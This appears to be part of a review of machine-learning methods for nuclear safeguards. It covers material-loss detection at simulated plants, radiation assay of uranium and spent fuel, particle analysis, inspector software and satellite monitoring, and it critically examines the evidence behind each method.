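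*The Power of Priors* (Shoman and Honnold, 2022) reviews several decades of attempts to make this connection. Engineers have used process data to mark events such as tank transfers, and have compared readings with the output of simple models. Some production plants use such methods to a degree, but the results are mixed. The models were too simple and required a lot of knowledge about the particular plant, and someone had to set alarm thresholds for many signals at once.

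Machine learning seems well suited to detecting losses because a neural network can learn relationships among many signals without an engineer specifying them. A network trained on a plant's normal operation can predict the next reading at each point, and a loss of material should make its predictions wrong. Evaluators could test the prediction errors alongside the material balance, or use them to reduce the number of samples.

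### A learned model of a reprocessing plant

Shoman and colleagues, from Sandia and Pacific Northwest, built such a system in 2021 for a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve spent fuel in acid and separate the plutonium and uranium. They had no data from a real plant and used a Sandia simulator that follows material through the vessels of a generic facility and adds realistic measurement errors. They ran it about 100 times with varying fuel, each run simulating 270 days, roughly an operating year. The system tracked five radioactive isotopes that instruments could plausibly observe at such a plant.

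A single network could not learn the whole plant, so the team trained separate ones for the separation columns, an evaporator and a buffer tank. Two of the networks were recurrent, like the one tested on cask footage, because a mixing tank's output depends on its earlier inputs. Each network predicted a reading, and the system recorded the difference between the prediction and the measurement.

These gaps are never zero, even in normal operation, so a second program flagged unusual ones. It used an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits. The system required no examples of losses. Because measurement error makes some normal hours look unusual, it raised an alarm only when it had flagged enough hours in a recent stretch.

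The results depended heavily on the sensors' calibration. With independently calibrated sensors, as is usual at real plants, the learned system did worse than Page's test on SITMUF and performed very poorly in most of the loss scenarios. The networks compared signals from different parts of the plant, so mismatched errors, such as one sensor reading 1% high and another 2% low, interfered with the comparison. Performance was worse still with data from several measurement campaigns, each with its own calibration errors, because the networks learned those errors as if they were part of the plant's behaviour.

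The team then simulated cross-calibration, in which technicians adjust the sensors against each other until they all have the same error. The learned system now outperformed the standard test, which gained little from the change. But this comparison also assumed enough training data, the best choice of alarm settings and no disturbances at the plant, and the team called the result optimistic. Evans (2024), in *Safeguards applications*, similarly summarises Sandia's position that learned methods could make better use of existing data and rely less on laboratory analysis, but that they need particular calibration and set-up to perform well.

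Each of those assumptions is hard to meet. No reprocessing plant has 100 years of records, and with less data the system became much worse at detecting the harder losses. The decline was greatest at the evaporator, where a steady flow turns into batches. Among alarm settings with the same 5% false alarm rate, the choice changed the probability of detecting one type of loss by 23%.

Disturbances may be the most difficult problem in practice. The team simulated an event that temporarily altered part of the plant, and the network's predictions did not recover afterwards. A lasting change, such as a failed sensor or a damaged vessel, had the same effect. Operators can retrain the network on the plant's new behaviour, but someone must first confirm that this behaviour is harmless, because the network will then treat it as normal. The team also expected a system trained at one reprocessing plant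 to work badly at another. It concluded that learned methods were unlikely to replace the standard ones soon and would probably complement them.

A 2020 poster by Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues, *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards*, listed the ability to outperform traditional approaches among the advantages of learned methods. But by 2022, Shoman and Honnold judged that systems trained without examples of losses would probably do worse than existing accountancy in most cases. They explain that traditional accountancy contains strong prior knowledge, while the network starts with almost none. For example, the balance equation already includes the fact that uranium is conserved, and a network has to infer something like it from noisy readings.

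### Training on simulated losses

The alternative is supervised learning, in which the training data includes labelled losses. This generally gives a stronger detector, but developers have no real diversions to use as examples, so they have to simulate them.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest, working with Sandia, reported the most favourable comparison in *Neural Assessment Of Non-destructive Assay For Material Accountancy* (Grimes, Wilson and colleagues, 2021). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict how material would move through a reprocessing plant, using hundreds of simulated runs, some normal and some with diversions. On simulations kept out of the training, deviations from its predictions often separated losses from normal runs better than Page's test did, even though Page's test had the results of laboratory samples. The abstract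 gives no figures for "often". Because the training and test runs came from the same simulator, the result is good evidence that the network had learned the simulated plant but weaker evidence that it would work at a real one.

Shoman and Honnold looked at what happens when a loss differs from the training examples. They simulated a centrifuge enrichment plant fitted with an existing monitoring instrument that records pressure, temperature and other signals. They defined three types of loss, trained a standard time-series classifier on one type at a time, and tested it on all three. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high. (The camera software in the example at the start, with 90% recall and 15% precision, has an F1 score of 0.26.)

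| Loss type in training | Score on normal operation | Score on type 1 | Score on type 2 | Score on type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Type 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Type 3 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The classifier detected the losses it had been trained on and missed nearly all the others. This is a serious defect for an inspectorate, because a state could divert material in a way the developers had not anticipated.

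Shoman and Honnold then tried training on deliberately artificial losses, such as random changes at every monitored point. These examples did not need to be realistic, because their purpose was to teach the classifier which signals matter. Scores on the unseen types improved a great deal. One artificial set gave 0.94, 0.64 and 0.06 on the three types, and another gave 0.41, 0.60 and 0.57. No set did well on all three, and the second, though more even, also lowered the score on normal operation to 0.87. The experiment did not include Page's test, and F1 scores are not detection probabilities, so it does not show whether any of these classifiers would beat ordinary accounting.

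*Machine Learning Approaches for Nuclear Material Accounting Data from Irradiation and Reprocessing*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes an effort to apply machine learning to transaction data, the accounting entries that record each movement of material. These records are much closer to what an inspectorate already holds than sensor readings are.

### Near-perfect scores on simulated data

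Newer models have produced much better results. *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking* (Huang, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes MALTS, a system that researchers at GE Vernova and Sandia developed for plants that recycle used fuel. Operators currently have to stop such a plant to take a full inventory, and the developers hope continuous tracking could shorten the shutdowns and save hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

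MALTS compresses readings from 63 simulated measurement points into a short running summary that keeps the main patterns and drops much of the noise. It predicts the next readings from that summary, and a large error signals a possible loss. The developers trained it on 100 normal runs and tested it on 30 normal runs and 30 with a leak for each of three leak types. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to the average precision used for cask detectors and equals 1 for a perfect detector. MALTS scored between 0.99 and 1.00 at every noise level. Three other neural networks matched it with almost no noise but fell to between 0.84 and 0.92 at the highest level.

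MALTS clearly improves on other neural networks tested on the same data. But Huang and colleagues did not compare it with Page's test or any other standard accounting test, although the Sandia toolkit that generated their data includes material accounting routines. Half of the test runs for each leak type contained a leak, whereas leaks are much rarer at a real plant. The developers describe their measure as insensitive to how common leaks are, but precision falls as leaks become rarer. Thirty normal runs are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a detector with no false alarms in 30 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

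Running a learned model alongside a working plant's normal accounts for several years and counting its alarms would be more informative. Huang and colleagues mention continuing field tests, and they plan to study how maintenance and operators' actions affect the system. A team from Canadian Nuclear Laboratories has also considered the older cumulative-sum tests together with machine learning, in a paper on material accounting presented at the American Nuclear Society's *Advances in Nuclear Nonproliferation Technology and Policy Conference* (2025).

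### Simulated data and its limits

Almost all of this work depends on simulators because real plant data is confidential and costly to obtain. Simulators also let researchers remove material at a time they choose, so they know exactly when the loss occurred. Researchers can also test two methods on the same data, which is the only fair way to compare them.

A simulator may leave out things its developers did not think of, such as a valve that sticks in cold weather or a shift that records tank levels late. A network trained on simulated runs without these quirks may treat them as anomalies. Shoman and Honnold tested part of this problem by training a classifier on data in which the normal level of some signals was wrong. The errors made little difference because the classifier hardly used those signals. They concluded that a simulator may need to be accurate only for the signals that matter.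 This is encouraging, but someone must still identify those signals, and an error in one of them could make the classifier less reliable.

Inspectorates cannot give a state's accounts to outside statisticians, who have therefore had little data to practise on. According to Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection*, the IAEA now also uses machine-learning models to generate realistic simulated accounting and verification data. Outside contributors use the data to develop methods of statistical evaluation, and the agency uses it for internal training. The agency has adopted this use of machine learning, unlike the loss detectors, and a mistake in simulated data cannot directly harm anyone. A method that works on simulated data may still fail on real accounts, so the agency would have to test it again on its own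 records. If the generating models learn from those records, the agency would also have to make sure that they do not reproduce any.

Some researchers want to go further and use a digital twin, a simulation that runs in step with the real plant. *Nuclear Data for Digital Twins* (Tsvetkov, 2026) describes one for safeguards that would combine physical models, live sensor data, material accounts and machine learning for detecting anomalies. Tsvetkov says its credibility would depend on the quality of the nuclear data, validation and openness about uncertainty. The American Nuclear Society and the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management held a webinar on the subject, which the American Nuclear Society reported in September (*ANS and INMM host webinar on digital twins and safeguards*, 2026).

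### Explaining an alarm to the operator

When an ordinary material balance raises an alarm, the operator knows how much material is missing (0.8 kg, for example), from which area and over what period, and which measurements went into that figure. An alarm from a neural network means only that recent readings differ from the network's predictions, and the cause may be harmless, such as a new pump. The 2020 Sandia poster lists as a drawback of learned methods that operators find them difficult to interpret, and describes traditional safeguards as "interpretable and proven".

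Developers have tried to narrow the gap. When MALTS detects a leak, it passes the suspicious measurement points to a vision-language model, which uses the plant's flow diagram to sort them from upstream to downstream. Staff can then start with the first one. In tests, the true starting point was nearly always first on the list. Shoman and Honnold used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a classifier's result, and found that their artificial training sets led the classifier to rely more on the relevant signals.

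Both techniques help people decide where to look, but neither estimates how much material is missing. This matters little if an alarm only prompts inspectors to take extra samples, because an opaque alarm then takes up some time and the samples show whether there was a loss. If learned monitoring replaced the samples, the inspectorate would have to defend its finding to a state using only a prediction error, and the state would have good reason to object.

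### Molten-salt reactors

New reactor designs make accounting harder. The IAEA's accounts for an ordinary reactor are simple because the fuel stays in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, while computer codes estimate how much plutonium has built up inside. In a liquid-fuelled molten-salt reactor, the uranium is dissolved in hot salt that circulates through the plant, so there are no assemblies to count. *MC&A for Molten Salt Reactors*, an Oak Ridge presentation (Hogue, 2026), classes these plants as both reactors and bulk facilities.

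Ordinary accounting would work for molten salt reactors in principle. *Material Accountancy for Molten Salt Reactors (2024)*, a Sandia report, found no substantial statistical barrier to using it. But these reactors contain a large amount of fissile material during operation. Errors grow with the amount measured, so material unaccounted for (MUF) becomes very uncertain and the probability of detecting a loss falls. Hogue (2025) adds practical difficulties: the salt is corrosive, taking a measurement may disturb operation, material may be in several process streams at once, and many suitable instruments are at an early stage of development.

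Oak Ridge proposes that operators keep traditional accounts, with periodic inventories, for material outside the reactor, and monitor specific places to detect removal from the reactor itself. To find out how well inventories inside the reactor could be checked, the laboratory simulated four designs with thermal outputs from 180 to 2,250 megawatts over four to seven years of operation. For a 180-megawatt design, it assumed an uncertainty of 8% in the inventory predicted by computer codes and 5% in the measured inventory. With errors of that size, predicted and measured plutonium can differ even if none is missing. TerraPower, an American reactor developer, also presented work on the effect of uncertain burnup calculations at the 2025 conference.

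Learned models could be most useful here, because they might detect a removal from its effect on the salt's composition without first establishing the total. In *Exploring diversion pathway analysis of a generic molten salt fast reactor* (2025), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory simulated normal operation and several diversion cases, and found five isotopes whose levels differed statistically between them. These isotopes emit gamma rays that a detector could measure, and the differences persisted after the diversion. A related conference paper, *Exploring Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, describes how to apply machine learning to large sets of such simulations, which map the range of normal behaviour. In *Use of Machine Learning Models for Molten Salt Reactor Safeguards* (2024), Kovacevic, Soares and colleagues simulated eight years of a reactor's operation with and without plutonium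 removal, and used learned models to compare the signals detectors would record.

A statistical difference between two sets of simulations is not enough for a working alarm, which would need real detectors and a known false alarm rate. Data are also scarcer than at existing plants. A reprocessing plant lacks examples of diversion but can supply years of normal operation, whereas few molten-salt reactors have ever run. The best known is Oak Ridge's experimental reactor of the 1960s. A model would have to learn even normal behaviour from a simulator, and the first commercial plants may well behave differently. Data from those plants' early years will probably improve these methods more than better networks will.

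### Pebble-bed reactors

Pebble-bed reactors are fueled by graphite balls about the size of a tennis ball, each containing thousands of coated uranium particles. A large core can hold hundreds of thousands of these pebbles, and in many designs each one passes through several times before the operator removes it. Because the pebbles are separate objects, an inspectorate could in principle count them, but they look alike and move constantly, so the accounting is more like that of a bulk plant.

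One answer is to identify individual pebbles. At the 2024 annual meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, Fang and Di Fulvio presented a way to do this quickly with X-ray computed tomography. The particles lie in a different random arrangement in every pebble, which could serve as a fingerprint. If this worked at the speed of a running reactor, inspectors could follow each pebble as an item and rely much less on statistics. It would also turn part of the accounting problem into image recognition, where machine learning has a better record than with process data.

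Papers at the 2025 conference covered signs of misuse visible from outside a pebble-bed reactor, and statistical accounting tests for the factories that make the coated particles, where the uranium is still in bulk form. For heat-pipe microreactors, a team from Oregon State University and Idaho National Laboratory examined how the number and placement of sensors affect a learned model's predictions in selected diversion scenarios. In January 2026, the IAEA listed safeguards for advanced reactors, including small modular reactors and microreactors, among the 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside support.

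## Radiation measurements, samples and on-site inspection

The accuracy of a material account depends on the measurements in it, so inspectors make their own to check the operator's. They usually use non-destructive assay, in which they measure the radiation that passes through the walls of a closed container and compare it with what the declared material should emit. Researchers have tried machine learning at nearly every stage of this work, mostly on simulations and laboratory samples.

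### Gamma rays and neutrons

Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies. A detector records the energy of every ray it absorbs, and software plots the counts by energy as a spectrum, in which each isotope appears as a set of peaks. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, has a strong peak at about 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV).

The IAEA's standard measurement of enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in the uranium, uses that one peak. Thick uranium absorbs most of its own gamma rays, so the detector sees only the layer nearest to it, and the count rate depends on the enrichment and not on the total amount. The inspector first measures a standard of known enrichment. If a 4.46% standard gives 1,000 counts a second and a similar item gives 435, the item's enrichment is:

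4.46% × 435 / 1,000 = 1.94%

This works only if the item resembles the standard. A thicker container wall absorbs more of the rays, so the inspector needs to know the wall thickness and have a calibration for that kind of container. *Machine Learning technique for isotopic determination of radioisotopes using HPGe γ-ray spectra* (Khatiwada, Klasky and colleagues, 2023) reports that simple detectors can reach 1% precision on clean uranium, but that traces of minor uranium isotopes can bias the result by 5 to 10%.

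Neutron measurements are most useful for plutonium because some of its isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release neutrons, which pass through dense material that would stop gamma rays. A neutron counter gives the amount of plutonium-240, and the gamma spectrum gives its share of the total. If the counter indicates 100 grams of plutonium-240 and the share is 20%, the container holds about 500 grams of plutonium. Any error in the share causes an error in the calculated mass, and therefore in the material balance.

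As with a material balance, the inspector then compares any gap between the measured figure and the operator's with the measurement uncertainty. *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (Vavrek, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) reports a measurement of 1.974%, with an uncertainty of 0.020 percentage points, for a sample with a certified enrichment of 1.942%. The difference is 1.6 times the uncertainty, which is unremarkable. Most research on learned methods for these measurements aims to reduce the uncertainty or to reach the same uncertainty in less time.

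### Learned models for isotopic composition

Specialists who need the full isotopic mix use high-purity germanium detectors, which separate close peaks well but need cooling. Conventional software for these spectra, such as FRAM, compares several peaks from the same isotope. Physicists know the true ratio between those peaks, so the measured ratio indicates how much the container absorbed at each energy, without a reference standard. Each step of the analysis, including finding the peaks, subtracting the background and estimating the absorption, adds some error.

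A learned model can skip most of these steps. Khatiwada and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, trained several kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on more than 80,000 simulated spectra of uranium and plutonium objects. The models estimated the share of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 from the counts at 172 energies. The team then tested them on objects that differed from the training objects to varying degrees. The table gives the average error in percentage points for most of the models.

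| Trained on | Tested on | Uranium-235 | Plutonium-239 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cylinders | Other bare cylinders | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Bare spheres | Bare cylinders | 10 to 15 | 10 to 15 |
| Bare cylinders | Shielded cylinders | 10 to 15 | 5 to 10 |
| Shielded cylinders | Bare cylinders | Below 1 | Below 1 |

An error of 10 percentage points makes a uranium measurement useless for safeguards, since natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235 and ordinary reactor fuel no more than about 5%. The models failed because enrichment, shape and shielding all change the peaks, and a model trained on objects of a single shape can't separate the effect of shape from that of enrichment. Training on varied shielding largely fixed the problem for bare objects. When the team pooled all its simulations, the best model's error was 0.4 points for uranium and about 0.6 for plutonium.

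On the same simulated spectra, FRAM was off by 11 points for uranium and 7.4 for plutonium, so the learned models looked more than ten times better. But the same simulator had produced both the training and test spectra. On real measurements of uranium oxide, plutonium oxide, depleted uranium and a plutonium sphere, the best learned model, a neural network, was only about as accurate as FRAM. The team found that the simulator disagreed with real spectra at the lowest and highest energies. Leaving those energies out reduced the errors, but the team noted that this requires already knowing where the simulator is wrong.

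Khatiwada and colleagues wrote this work, now nearly four years old, for emergency teams who find an unknown object behind unknown shielding. Inspectors have an easier task because they usually know the container type and could use a model trained on that type. Some of that knowledge comes from the operator, however, so inspectors would still need to confirm it independently.

Measured spectra are a better starting point than simulated ones where enough of them exist. Oak Ridge's *Machine learning framework for predicting uranium enrichments from M400 CZT gamma spectra* describes a neural network for a portable detector that the IAEA is adopting. The work drew on a large stock of measured spectra, covering uranium oxide samples enriched from 0.31% to 93.17% and cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. The network put 99.35% of the oxide samples in the right enrichment class. This is a strong result,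 but a classification score does not measure how large the errors would be for enrichments between the classes. Laboratories hold only a small range of certified samples, so most items in a real plant would have enrichments between those of the samples.

Model developers are also working on ways to explain results. *Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (Emmons, Truax and colleagues, 2026) combines a model that identifies isotopes from their peaks with SHAP, the technique that Shoman and Honnold used on plant data to estimate how much each input contributed. SHAP suits gamma spectra particularly well because an analyst can check the peaks behind the model's answer against the isotope's known emission energies, a reference that plant sensor readings lack.

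In November 2026, the University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates received press coverage for an AI system for monitoring nuclear material. *Inteligência artificial poderá ajudar inspetores da ONU a detetar enriquecimento de urânio* (2026), a Portuguese news item from Green Savers, says the system could help UN inspectors detect uranium enrichment, but this potential use is not evidence of accuracy. Judging by the Los Alamos results, demonstrating accuracy would require measuring the system's errors on samples of known enrichment, in containers that differ from those in the training data.

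### Selecting the best parts of a detector

For decades, inspectors measured enrichment with sodium iodide detectors, which are cheap and efficient. According to the US national laboratory Berkeley Lab, these detectors also blur neighbouring energies together and drift with temperature. The IAEA is replacing them with the M400, a compact cadmium zinc telluride instrument that gives sharper peaks and works without cooling. However, signal quality varies considerably within each crystal, so some parts of the detector blur peaks that other parts record sharply.

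Vavrek and colleagues used machine learning to decide which parts to ignore. The M400 has four crystals, and its electronics divide each one into an 11 × 11 grid and also by depth, which makes about 24,000 small volumes. A program cannot try every selection, because there are around 10^7285 of them. It therefore works in stages:

1. It describes the spectrum from each small volume as a weighted sum of a few basic shapes, which it learns from the data.
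2. It puts volumes with similar weights into the same group, usually two to six groups in all.
3. It adds up the spectra of various combinations of groups and runs each total through GEM, the program the IAEA itself uses to calculate enrichment.
4. It keeps the combination with the lowest uncertainty.

Dropping a group loses counts, which raises the uncertainty, and removes poor signals, which lowers it. The search finds the best compromise.

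The test used M400s from six US laboratories, with a 4.46% uranium standard for calibration and the 1.942% standard as the unknown. After 30-minute measurements, the selection reduced the uncertainty by 20% on average, and by between 12% and 26% on the individual detectors, although it discarded 30% to 46% of the useful counts. It also saved time, which would help an inspector with dozens of cylinders to check in a day. The selected volumes reached the uncertainty of a full 30-minute measurement about ten times faster on average, and that of a 5-minute measurement nearly four times faster.

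The enrichment estimates did not become more accurate overall. Three detectors came closer to the certified value and three moved further from it. The estimate from the Los Alamos detector moved from 1.951% to 2.004%, leaving an error almost four times its new, smaller uncertainty. An inspector who relied on that uncertainty alone would have questioned a correct declaration. On one detector, a random selection by depth did better than any learned selection. The program chose the volumes and measured the gain on the same data, so the gain on new items could be smaller. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that one selection might serve many detectors, since the best choices looked alike on four of the six, but they have not tested this.

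Even so, this is one of the more practical ideas in the field, because the learned step only selects which signals to use. A physics-based program that inspectorates and operators already know still calculates the enrichment, so nobody has to accept a figure from a neural network.

### Checking spent fuel

Spent fuel makes up most of the material under safeguards, according to *Identification of diversions in spent PWR fuel assemblies by PDET signatures*, a study of neural networks for a neutron and gamma instrument. For each assembly, the operator declares the fuel's initial enrichment, its burnup (the energy the reactor extracted from it) and its cooling time. Inspectors measure the neutrons or gamma rays from the assembly, or the blue Cherenkov light it produces in the pond, and compare the result with an estimate based on the declared values.

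A learned model can reverse the calculation and estimate the declared values from the radiation. The inspector can then compare the declaration with an independent estimate. Rossa and Borella (2021), in *Inferring initial enrichment, burnup, and cooling time of spent fuel assemblies*, found that their best neural networks could determine enrichment and burnup to within 12%. Cooling time was the hardest to estimate, but adding a data processing step brought the estimates to within 4%. Combining several detectors also improved the estimates considerably.

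*Machine Learning-Based Inversion of Axial-Segment Characterization for Spent Fuel Materials* (2026), from the University of South China and two partner institutions, addresses the same problem using gamma rays from caesium-134, caesium-137 and europium-154. These isotopes decay at very different rates. Caesium-134 has a half-life of about two years and caesium-137 about thirty, so the ratio between them changes steadily as the fuel cools. All three quantities affect the measurements together, which makes the problem hard to solve by hand and a reasonable one for a trained model.

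A fuel assembly could match its declaration overall and still have some of its pins missing. Al-dbissi, Pázsit and Vinai (2026), in *Reconstructing patterns of missing fuel pins in PWR spent nuclear fuel assemblies*, tested whether a neural network can find the missing pins. Their work at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden is entirely simulated. They modelled a common type of assembly with 264 fuel pins and 24 empty guide tubes, into which an inspectorate could lower small neutron detectors. Four detectors in each tube measure the neutron flux and the direction in which it increases.

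The network was convolutional, like the cask detectors for camera footage, but its input was a grid of neutron readings instead of a photograph. It classified each of the 264 positions as "intact" or "replaced". The data came from 110 simulated assemblies, one intact and 109 with some pins replaced by dummies. The team trained the network on all but one assembly, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every assembly had served as the test.

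With all the measurements as input, the network scored an F1 of 0.91 on intact pins and 0.73 on replaced ones, where 1 is perfect. A simpler neural network from the team's earlier work scored 0.89 and 0.72, so the new design helped only slightly. Better inputs helped more, as the new network scored 0.60 on replaced pins when it was given only the slow neutrons and no directional information.

An inspector does not need to find the exact pin, so the team also counted a replaced pin as found if the network had marked it or one of its neighbours. By that measure, 99 of the 110 assemblies scored above 0.80, and the team concluded that the network reliably found the right region in 90% of cases. The team also varied the burnup, and the best version scored 0.97 or more when the network had trained on the same replacements at a different burnup. When the replacements were new as well, the best versions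 scored between 0.72 and 0.80, so much of the near-perfect score came from recognising familiar cases.

The most serious weakness is that the network tended to report replaced pins even in the one intact assembly, as might be expected when almost every training example had some. Nearly all the assemblies in a real pond are intact, so this tendency would send inspectors after many false alarms. One intact case is also far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Al-dbissi and colleagues propose first using a separate model, trained on equal numbers of intact and altered assemblies, to decide whether anything is missing. Only the assemblies it flagged would go on to the pin-by-pin analysis.

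The first model would be more valuable than the second, since an inspector who knows that something is missing can call for a closer examination without knowing exactly where the gap is. Both models would also have to work with real detectors. The simulated neutron readings had a statistical uncertainty of about 0.1%, and a brief measurement under water is likely to be noisier. The Chalmers team has already made its setup more realistic in one respect by leaving out the central tube, which its earlier studies used but which detectors cannot reach in a real assembly.

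### Swipes and microscopic particles

Radiation measurements check material that an inspector can find. To look for signs of undeclared material or work, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to laboratories. Handling uranium leaves dust particles that are typically a few micrometres across or smaller, according to the Swedish Museum of Natural History, which develops methods for measuring them. A laboratory picks out individual uranium particles and fires a beam of ions at each one. The beam knocks atoms loose, and the instrument sorts them by mass. This gives the particle's enrichment and can help establish its age and origin.

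The laboratory measures particles one at a time because an average hides the unusual ones. If 999 particles are natural uranium and one is enriched to 5%, the average enrichment is 0.715%, compared with 0.711% for natural uranium alone. The inspectorate wants to know about the enriched particle, which is obvious when measured by itself.

Syria allowed the IAEA to take environmental samples in 2024, and the agency found many natural uranium particles at one of three locations, according to GPS Daily's *UN nuclear watchdog says finds uranium particles at Syria site*. The analysis indicated that the uranium had been chemically processed. The Syrian authorities said that they had no information to explain the particles, and the agency went back for more samples. The particles gave the agency a reason to investigate further, but they could not show who had processed the uranium or why.

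New instruments are making this work faster and more informative. Spectroscopy (2025), a trade magazine, describes a technique that measures thousands of particles within minutes, with a relative standard deviation as low as 2%. Conventional methods are precise but can take much longer. *Development of correlated FIB-ToF-SIMS and SEM-AM methods* (2026) describes how researchers at two Australian universities are combining different types of microscope and mass spectrometer to find enriched particles and then characterise them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Simultaneous detection of uranium isotopes, fluorine advances nuclear nonproliferation monitoring* reports the first simultaneous measurement of fluorine and uranium isotopes in a single particle. Plants convert uranium into a fluorine compound before enriching it, so finding both elements together may help inspectors work out what the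 material was for.

None of these techniques is machine learning, but they produce far more measurements than an analyst can compare by hand with results from past inspections. The IAEA is developing software to make that comparison. Schneeweiss and colleagues list automated matching of particles against a global database of samples among the agency's machine-learning projects, along with change detection in satellite images. They report that these approaches have improved the review of information, but they give no error rates for the matching.

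A basic matching program would treat each particle as a short list of isotope ratios and look for database entries with similar lists, allowing for measurement uncertainty. A larger database is more useful but also produces more coincidental matches. If the database held 10,000 entries and each unrelated entry had a 1% chance of looking like a match, every new particle would produce about 100 coincidental matches. Many plants make fuel of similar enrichment, so some plants would be impossible to tell apart by the main isotopes alone. Particles also travel on clothing and equipment. More ratios, more precise measurements and additional clues such as fluorine reduce the number of coincidental matches. The software is useful for giving an analyst a short list of past samples to examine.

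### Inspectors' assistants and portable models

Inspectors spend much of their day on clerical work, such as reading numbers off containers, comparing them with the operator's list, examining seals and writing notes. Sandia National Laboratories has been developing a digital assistant, Inspecta, to take over some of these tasks. *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections* (Shoman, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes two and a half years of this work, which aims to help inspectors finish faster and have more time for tasks that need human judgement. Sandia has demonstrated several functions at laboratory scale, including seal examination and note-taking.

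"At the edge" means that the models run on the inspector's device rather than on a distant server. Nuclear plants often have no usable wireless connection, and operators would object to a device that sent pictures or speech from inside the plant to an outside computer. But a phone or tablet has much less memory and computing power than a data centre, so developers must use small models or compress larger ones, for example by storing a model's numbers with fewer digits. Compression usually makes a model slightly less accurate.

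How much accuracy matters depends on the task. If the assistant misreads a digit on a container, the wrong number will seldom match another entry on the operator's list, so the inspector will see a discrepancy and look again. If it wrongly judges a seal to be intact, there is no discrepancy to prompt a second look. Inspectorates could begin with tasks like reading container numbers and leave judgments about seals to people, using the software only to point out details on the seal.

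Neither Inspecta nor a portable model of this kind was among the AI tools that the IAEA had reported using by mid-2025.

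## Finding and monitoring nuclear sites in satellite images

Inspectors can measure nuclear fuel or take swipe samples only where a state lets them in. Satellites can photograph sites without permission, so their images are among the few sources of evidence on sites that a state has not declared or has closed to inspectors. The IAEA acquired 556 satellite images in 2017, according to Parada and colleagues, and more than 2,800 in 2025. Thousands of nuclear facilities could be of interest, and a data scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the agency is "especially interested" in applying machine learning to satellite monitoring.

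### What analysts look for

*A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) divides an analyst's work into four steps: establishing context, collecting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists published the guide for new analysts, and it uses a Chinese reactor, the CFR-600, as its example. Context comes first because an image alone rarely identifies a building. An analyst who knows that a state has announced a reactor on a certain stretch of coast can match a round foundation pit there to the reactor building. Without that knowledge, the analyst could not rule out that the pit was for a storage tank.

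Construction is the easiest activity to see. Analysts follow excavations, heaps of removed rock, new roads and fences over months or years. Traffic is harder to interpret, because a lorry at a gate looks the same whatever it carries. At declared plants, the most useful signs are those that show the plant is operating. Vapour rising from a cooling tower or warm water flowing into a river indicates that a reactor is running, and Parada and colleagues note that analysts can use such emissions to estimate how much nuclear material a facility uses or produces. The IAEA also uses satellite images to check the site layouts that states declare, monitor closed facilities and plan inspections.

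Floating reactors could make satellite images more important, because operators can tow them far from where inspectors last saw them. *Applying Safeguards to Floating Nuclear Power Plants via Commercial Satellite Imagery* (2025) lists visible signs for each stage of a plant's life, from construction and fuel loading to decommissioning, and rates how easy each sign would be to detect in three types of commercial imagery.

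### Optical, radar and thermal sensors

Most satellite images of nuclear sites are optical, meaning they are photographs taken in reflected sunlight. The sharpest commercial images show details about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a lorry from a car. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with a resolution of 10 metres, which is too coarse to show a lorry but fine enough to show a new road. They return to the same place every few days.

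Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record how strongly the ground reflects them, so they work at night and through cloud. Flat desert looks dark in their images, and buildings, walls and graded roads look bright, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

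Radar can also detect ground movement. Software compares the returning waves from two passes over the same place, and a small shift between them shows that the surface has risen or sunk, sometimes by less than a centimetre. Jaewoo Shin, an analyst at Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group in Vienna, has proposed using this technique to monitor uranium mines that use in-situ leaching, in which operators pump a solution through the ore underground and bring the dissolved uranium up through wells. In-situ leaching now accounts for more than half of the world's uranium mining, but it leaves few or no signs in optical images because there is no pit. Shin's example is West Mynkuduk, one of Kazakhstan's largest mines of this kind.

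Thermal sensors record infrared radiation from warm surfaces and can show a heated roof or a plume of warm water. Their images are coarse. Those from the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 metres, so one pixel may cover a whole building. Multispectral sensors split light into several bands and hyperspectral sensors into hundreds, which helps to distinguish types of rock, soil or vegetation that look alike to the eye.

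### Detecting change at a known site

The IAEA is developing machine learning for change detection, among other tasks, according to Schneeweiss and colleagues. The software aligns two images of the same place from different dates, so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both. It then compares each pixel, or each object such as a building, with its counterpart and marks those that differ by more than a set amount.

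Software that compares two images pixel by pixel marks far too many changes. A site of one square kilometre contains four million pixels at half-metre resolution. If shadows, snow or a slightly different viewing angle altered only 1% of them, the software would mark 40,000 pixels even though nothing had happened on the ground.

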